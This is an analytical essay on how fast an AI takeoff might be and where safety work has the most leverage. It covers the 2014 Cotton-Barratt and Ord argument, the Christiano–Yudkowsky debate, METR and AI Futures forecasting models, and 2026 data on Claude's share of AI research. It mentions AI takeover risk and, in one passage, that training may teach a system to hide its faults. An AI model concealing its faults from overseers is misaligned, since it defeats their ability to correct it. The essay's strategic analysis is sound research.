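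Another early reader of the 2014 note thought fast takeoffs too unlikely to deserve most of the attention, and suggested preparing for one that lasts a few years. But low probability alone doesn't defeat the argument. If a slow takeoff would receive 100 times as much work, a fast one has to be less likely than about 1% before preparing for the slow one becomes the better choice. The reader's better point was that the first people to work on a slow takeoff may shape how society approaches it. The direct model leaves this out because it treats early and later work as interchangeable, whereas early researchers who choose the right questions could make thousands of later researchers more productive.

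### Who would do the research

Takeoff speed also affects who works on safety, and therefore what an early researcher should work on. In a fast takeoff, the danger may never look much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about catastrophe would have to do most of the relevant research. They could treat safety as an ordinary technical problem and try to solve it. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems would show many of the same faults first, and companies would have commercial reasons to fix them. An early researcher would then do better to predict which parts of the problem companies will neglect.

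For example, developers will probably use existing models to help check the answers of new ones whether or not safety researchers suggest it, because the idea is obvious and easy to try. Early effort is better spent finding out where that method fails. Such neglected questions weaken the case for concentrating on a fast takeoff. A slow takeoff might receive 100 times as much work overall, but only twice as much on a question that companies have no reason to study. With a 10% chance of a fast takeoff, extra work on that question would have four or five times as much expected value in the slow scenario as in the fast one.

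Companies may also do little useful safety work even in a slow takeoff. They have an incentive to remove the faults that customers notice, but training for this may teach a system to hide its faults instead. The fixes might also be too specific, since patches that make a self-driving car behave well may not help much in controlling a more general AI. If so, a slow takeoff is less safe than Cotton-Barratt and Ord supposed, but early research is also more valuable for that scenario, because the total amount of relevant work is smaller.

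Ord counted serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another, as a reason to start early. It matters here too, because it can take years of argument, evidence and textbooks before every developer applies a new idea. If this takes eleven years and the takeoff lasts ten, even someone certain of a slow takeoff would be wrong to wait for it to begin.

### The same argument about timelines

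By 2026, people in the field were using the same reasoning to argue for preparing for advanced AI to arrive early. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, challenges the simple version of this argument. Leverage here means how much an effort would achieve if a particular scenario came true, regardless of how likely that scenario is.

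Forethought compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It expects faster takeoffs in the earlier scenarios. One reason is that AI can improve software more quickly than it can improve chips or build factories, and will probably automate software work first. Another is that if each improvement is hard to make, AI will both arrive later and advance more slowly afterwards. If this is right, preparing for early AI also helps prepare for a fast takeoff.

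Longer timelines also give money, skills and knowledge more time to grow, and a slower takeoff might give funders time to hire large numbers of controllable AI systems as researchers. Forethought concludes that leverage for reducing the risk of AI takeover is highest if AI research is automated in two to ten years. It says experienced researchers who can start at once should focus on the early part of that range, and funders on the later part. For improving the future in other ways, such as preventing a small group from seizing power with AI, it favours preparing for timelines of more than ten years.

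Forethought also asks how good the future would be if AI did not take over, since preventing a takeover is worth more if a good future follows. Its two authors each estimated the chance of avoiding four further failures: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, leaders with bad values, and a society that goes wrong when it reflects on its values or combines them. One author's estimates multiply to 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other's to 0.044 and 0.068. So one values a future without takeover 29% more highly if automation comes by 2035 rather than 2027, and the other 54% more highly. A person choosing to focus on the 2027 scenario on leverage alone would need to be able to reduce takeover risk by that much more in it than in the 2035 scenario.

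The authors put little trust in these figures, and write that making the estimates on a different day could have changed the ranking. The adjustment is also small compared with the other quantities in this debate, so it would matter only to someone whose options were already close. For illustration, dividing Cotton-Barratt's 3.3 by 1.54 leaves 2.1, which still favours early AI.

Ord now worries that AI safety specialists may focus too much on scenarios where transformative AI arrives early. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. In March 2026 his median date for it was 2038, and he gave an 80% chance that it would arrive between 3 and 100 years after that March. He wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for its early arrival, but he suspects that people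 already working on AI risk are betting on early arrival instead of merely hedging against it.

Ord recommends judging the field's work as a portfolio, which should include projects that need five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He accepts that direct safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

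Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of this but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He thinks early scenarios are more dangerous and easier to plan for, because less will have changed. He also expects work aimed at early AI to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late AI would be if it comes early. He puts a 25% chance on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five.

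Much of the disagreement comes from these probabilities. Ord puts the odds of arrival within five years at 1 to 4, while Greenblatt puts them at even. If an hour of work achieved twice as much in the early scenario, preparing for the later scenario would be twice as valuable by Ord's odds, and the reverse would be true by Greenblatt's. Some of the gap comes from how they define arrival, since AI could automate AI research before it transforms the rest of the world.

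Greenblatt's claim about transfer may matter more than the exact odds. Research on how to monitor today's models would probably still help in 2040, whereas training school students for careers in AI policy does almost nothing if the critical period is 2028. But focusing on early AI can do harm if AI comes late. An AI company can justify building powerful AI faster by arguing that it is coming soon anyway and that a careful developer ought to be at the front.

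## How fast a takeoff is now expected to be

Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked which takeoff speed would be better and left open which is more likely. Most of the later debate about likelihood goes back to a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, which also contained his economic definition of takeoff. Christiano expects change to be continuous but very rapid. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. He thought the two would probably come years apart.

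His main reason is that developers try to make AI useful. If a system would be worth a lot of money, a cruder version would be worth less but still a lot, and some company would have built it first. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that British output rose smoothly through the Industrial Revolution, and that most individual technologies have improved smoothly too.

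Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in September 2021, and the two then argued at length in writing. Yudkowsky's best counterexample is the human brain. With a modest number of added genes, an ape evolved into an animal that could fly to the Moon, while chimpanzees can't get a tenth of the way there. He infers that a small change in design can sometimes produce ability in many fields at once.

He also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. A reactor's behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to. After 10,000 generations, less than a ten-thousandth of the neutrons remain if that number is 0.999, but there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start if it is 1.001. An AI slightly too weak to keep improving itself might likewise come only a month, or even an hour, before one that can.

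Christiano answered that chimpanzees were never selected for being good at science, so their failure at it is little evidence of what a cruder AI could do. Companies do want AI to be good at science, and will make any easy improvements early. This is a good answer if companies already know roughly which design to work on. Yudkowsky doubts that they do, since many important inventions, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane, came from small teams outside the best-funded efforts.

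They also expected different things to happen beforehand. Christiano expected coding assistants to improve steadily until AI doubled the speed of the whole field, and thought the next doublings might take six months and then three. He expected companies to invest trillions of dollars along the way. Yudkowsky expected the world economy to stay roughly on trend until the end, because regulation would keep AI from changing housing, medicine and much else.

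Coding assistants have since improved much as Christiano described, and earn a lot of money. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites *Financial Times* figures for annualized revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year). Anthropic's reached $65 billion in July 2026, up from $47 billion in May, and OpenAI's was over $40 billion. This is some evidence for Christiano's view. But Yudkowsky had allowed for an AI industry worth a hundred billion dollars, and these sums are tiny compared with the world economy. In Christiano's four-year doubling, world output would grow by about $20 trillion in the first year.

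Economic growth may also be a poor warning sign. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could advance gradually and still have little effect on total output until it is close to transforming everything. Suppose AI makes up 0.1% of the economy and grows tenfold each year, while the rest grows at 3%. Total output would be only 16% higher after two years, but twice as high after three and eleven times as high after four. This takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI grew at a steady rate.

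### How AI could speed up AI research

Much of the dispute now concerns the use of AI to speed up AI research. AI companies employ people to write code, design experiments and interpret the results. If AI does more of this work, a company finds better training methods sooner. Those methods let it train a more capable model on the same chips, and the new model can do more of the research on its successor.

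Work that AI can't do slows this loop down. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Research goes twice as fast if AI does half the work, 10 times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%, so the last few percent make a large difference. At Anthropic, human code review is already the slow part, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

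Experiments are another limit, because researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. If experiments take up 40% of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project still goes only 2.5 times as fast. AI could help supply more chips, but only slowly. Progress also gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026 by a non-profit that measures what AI can do, puts most of this into one equation. S is software efficiency, or how much a model can do with a given number of chips:

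rate of improvement in S = labour^α × chips^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here α is how much extra labour helps, ζ is how much extra chips help, and β is how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. If AI does all the labour, so that labour rises in proportion to S, and the number of chips stays fixed, then the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(α − β). Progress speeds up if α is larger than β, and slows down if it is smaller.

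METR guesses that α is between about 0.1 and 0.35, and β between 0.3 and 1. With those values, progress with a fixed number of chips would almost always slow down, even after AI had replaced every human researcher. In METR's own model, AI never quite replaces them all, because METR assumes that people always keep some of the work. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI might become better than people at choosing experiments, which could change the answer.

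The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste, which covers choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A company with better taste learns more from each experiment, which helps most when chips are scarce. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the project therefore examines whether taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If it does, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes less time than the one before.

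That condition makes a large difference. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 19 months. If they all take the same time, ten doublings take five years, and if each takes 1.2 times as long, they take 13 years. The group assumed roughly 0.7 for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and the median in its newer model is 1.2, counting improvements in taste alone. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of the newer model's simulations, so the group is far from sure whether they will shorten or lengthen. Takeoffs in the full model are also faster than in these calculations, because it includes growth in the number of chips.

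### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. It counts an AI as superintelligent if, at virtually every cognitive task, the AI is ahead of the best people by twice as much as the best people are ahead of the typical professional. With co-author Eli Lifland's settings, the project's model gives a 26% chance that takeoff takes less than a year and a 43% chance that it takes less than three.

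Lifland then raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with chips and the wider economy. His own median is therefore between one and three years, while the model's is above three. An adjustment this large is a reason not to trust either figure very far. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, says he trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines.

Later in 2026 the group updated the model. It now accounts for the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from a better method, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly research taste improves, which makes them more likely. The group's forecasts assume development goes as fast as the technology allows, so a government limit or a voluntary pause could make the real takeoff longer.

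METR's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the original AI Futures model, and forecasts only an arrival date. Its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research is in 2032. The date depends most on β and on how much more capable AI must become to automate each further share of the work. If growth stayed at the rates METR assumes for early 2026, going from automating half of the work to 99% would take about 2.7 to 7.5 years. According to the same note, changing a single uncertain assumption in the AI Futures model, about the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

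Ord is more doubtful about an explosion. In his July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he said AI improving AI probably won't cause one, but credibly might. He thinks much depends on what kind of research is needed. AI could quickly make small adjustments to current designs, and its capabilities could grow explosively if those were enough. But making such adjustments faster would soon stop helping if progress needs rare new ideas, such as the original idea of building AI from networks of simple connected units.

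Ord also expects a delay after an explosion. A system that became superintelligent inside a data centre would be like a brilliant new graduate with no experience of running a company or reporting on a scandal. He guesses that it might need between six months and 20 years to reach senior-level performance, depending on the job. This affects how long a takeoff lasts in the 2014 sense, which ends when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas. If those areas include skills that take years of experience, an explosion in raw intelligence could still be part of a slow takeoff. But an AI could be dangerous without those skills, so safety researchers might not benefit from the extra years.

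| Forecast | Date of arrival | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 (Lifland's adjusted view) | Automated coder: median mid-2032 | Automated coder to superintelligence: 30% under one year, 60% under three |
| METR, February 2026 | Over 99% of AI research automated: median 2032 | No forecast |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI: median 2038 | No figure, but an explosion is unlikely |

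Forecasters disagree about how arrival dates and takeoff lengths are linked. In the December model, doublings shorten at least as sharply as in *AI 2027* in 17% of all simulations, but in about 35% of those where superhuman coding arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't convinced, and suspects that a late arrival could bring an extremely fast takeoff because so many chips would have accumulated by then.

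### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

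The rise is steep, but it is exaggerated because a task counts only once Claude leads it. A moderate improvement could therefore push many kinds of task past that threshold within a few months. Another problem is that Claude rated its own work.

More importantly, the share of work Claude does doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law implies that research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with tasks that people lead. Anthropic's August risk report gives a more direct estimate. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company thinks AI makes its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. So the loop has started, but it would take a series of such estimates to show whether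 each doubling will be quicker than the last.

Research taste is harder to measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. This is evidence that Claude's taste is improving, though choosing the next step is easier than deciding which project to start.

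AI systems have also become much better at reproducing published research. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests this, they succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Inventing a new method is harder than reproducing one, so this doesn't show that AI could replace a company's best researchers. But AI can speed up research a great deal just by running experiments that people have thought of.

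Claude writes a large majority of the code Anthropic puts into use, according to Benzinga, but the company's research has not doubled in speed. This may be because Claude's judgment lags behind its coding, though code review and slow experiments could also explain it.

The 2026 evidence fits a takeoff in which AI automates coding well before it automates research judgment. In the AI Futures model, the time between those two points is a large part of the takeoff. During that time, AI may do most of the routine work while people still choose the direction of research. This period could be long or short, depending on how quickly AI's research judgment improves after coding is automated.

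### Takeoffs of several months to a few years

Lifland gives a 30% chance of a takeoff lasting under a year, 30% for one to three years, and 40% for anything longer. By the 2014 note's definitions, the first would be fast and the other two slow, so the line between fast and slow falls well within the range forecasters now expect. Lifland also measures from the point when AI can do all of a company's coding, which may come before AI is near human level in most other areas. Takeoff in the note's sense could therefore be somewhat shorter.

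An 18-month takeoff would allow a lot of outside help, but mostly from people who already had useful skills, since students who began a doctorate when the takeoff started would not finish in time. Suppose that 1,000 researchers work on safety at the start, that 10,000 engineers and scientists join them after six months, and that the newcomers need three months to become useful. Together they would do 9,000 researcher-years of work in an 18-month takeoff. In a six-month takeoff the newcomers would arrive too late, and the total would be 500. In a four-year takeoff it would be 36,500. The 18-month takeoff would therefore allow 18 times as much work as the six-month one, far less than the hundreds of times that Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined for a slow takeoff.

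The public might react strongly without doing much that helps. Yudkowsky made this point against Christiano in 2021, using Covid as an example. People were alarmed, but governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed. Public attention has also been hard to predict. When the AI Futures Project checked *AI 2027* against events in 2026, it found that AI had advanced at roughly 70 to 90% of the predicted pace, but its survey measure of public attention had not risen. The group suspects that it chose a poor measure.

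People outside the companies also need to know that a takeoff has begun. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They suggest that governments agree in advance on events that would make them rethink their plans, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators check such figures. But the company sampled tasks from July and published the results in mid-September. A two-month delay would take up a third of a six-month takeoff and a ninth of an 18-month one.

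Even with good information, human attention would be scarce. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week for further checks and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to people. Reviewing such records probably takes less training than original safety research, so thousands of newcomers could take on this work within a few months.
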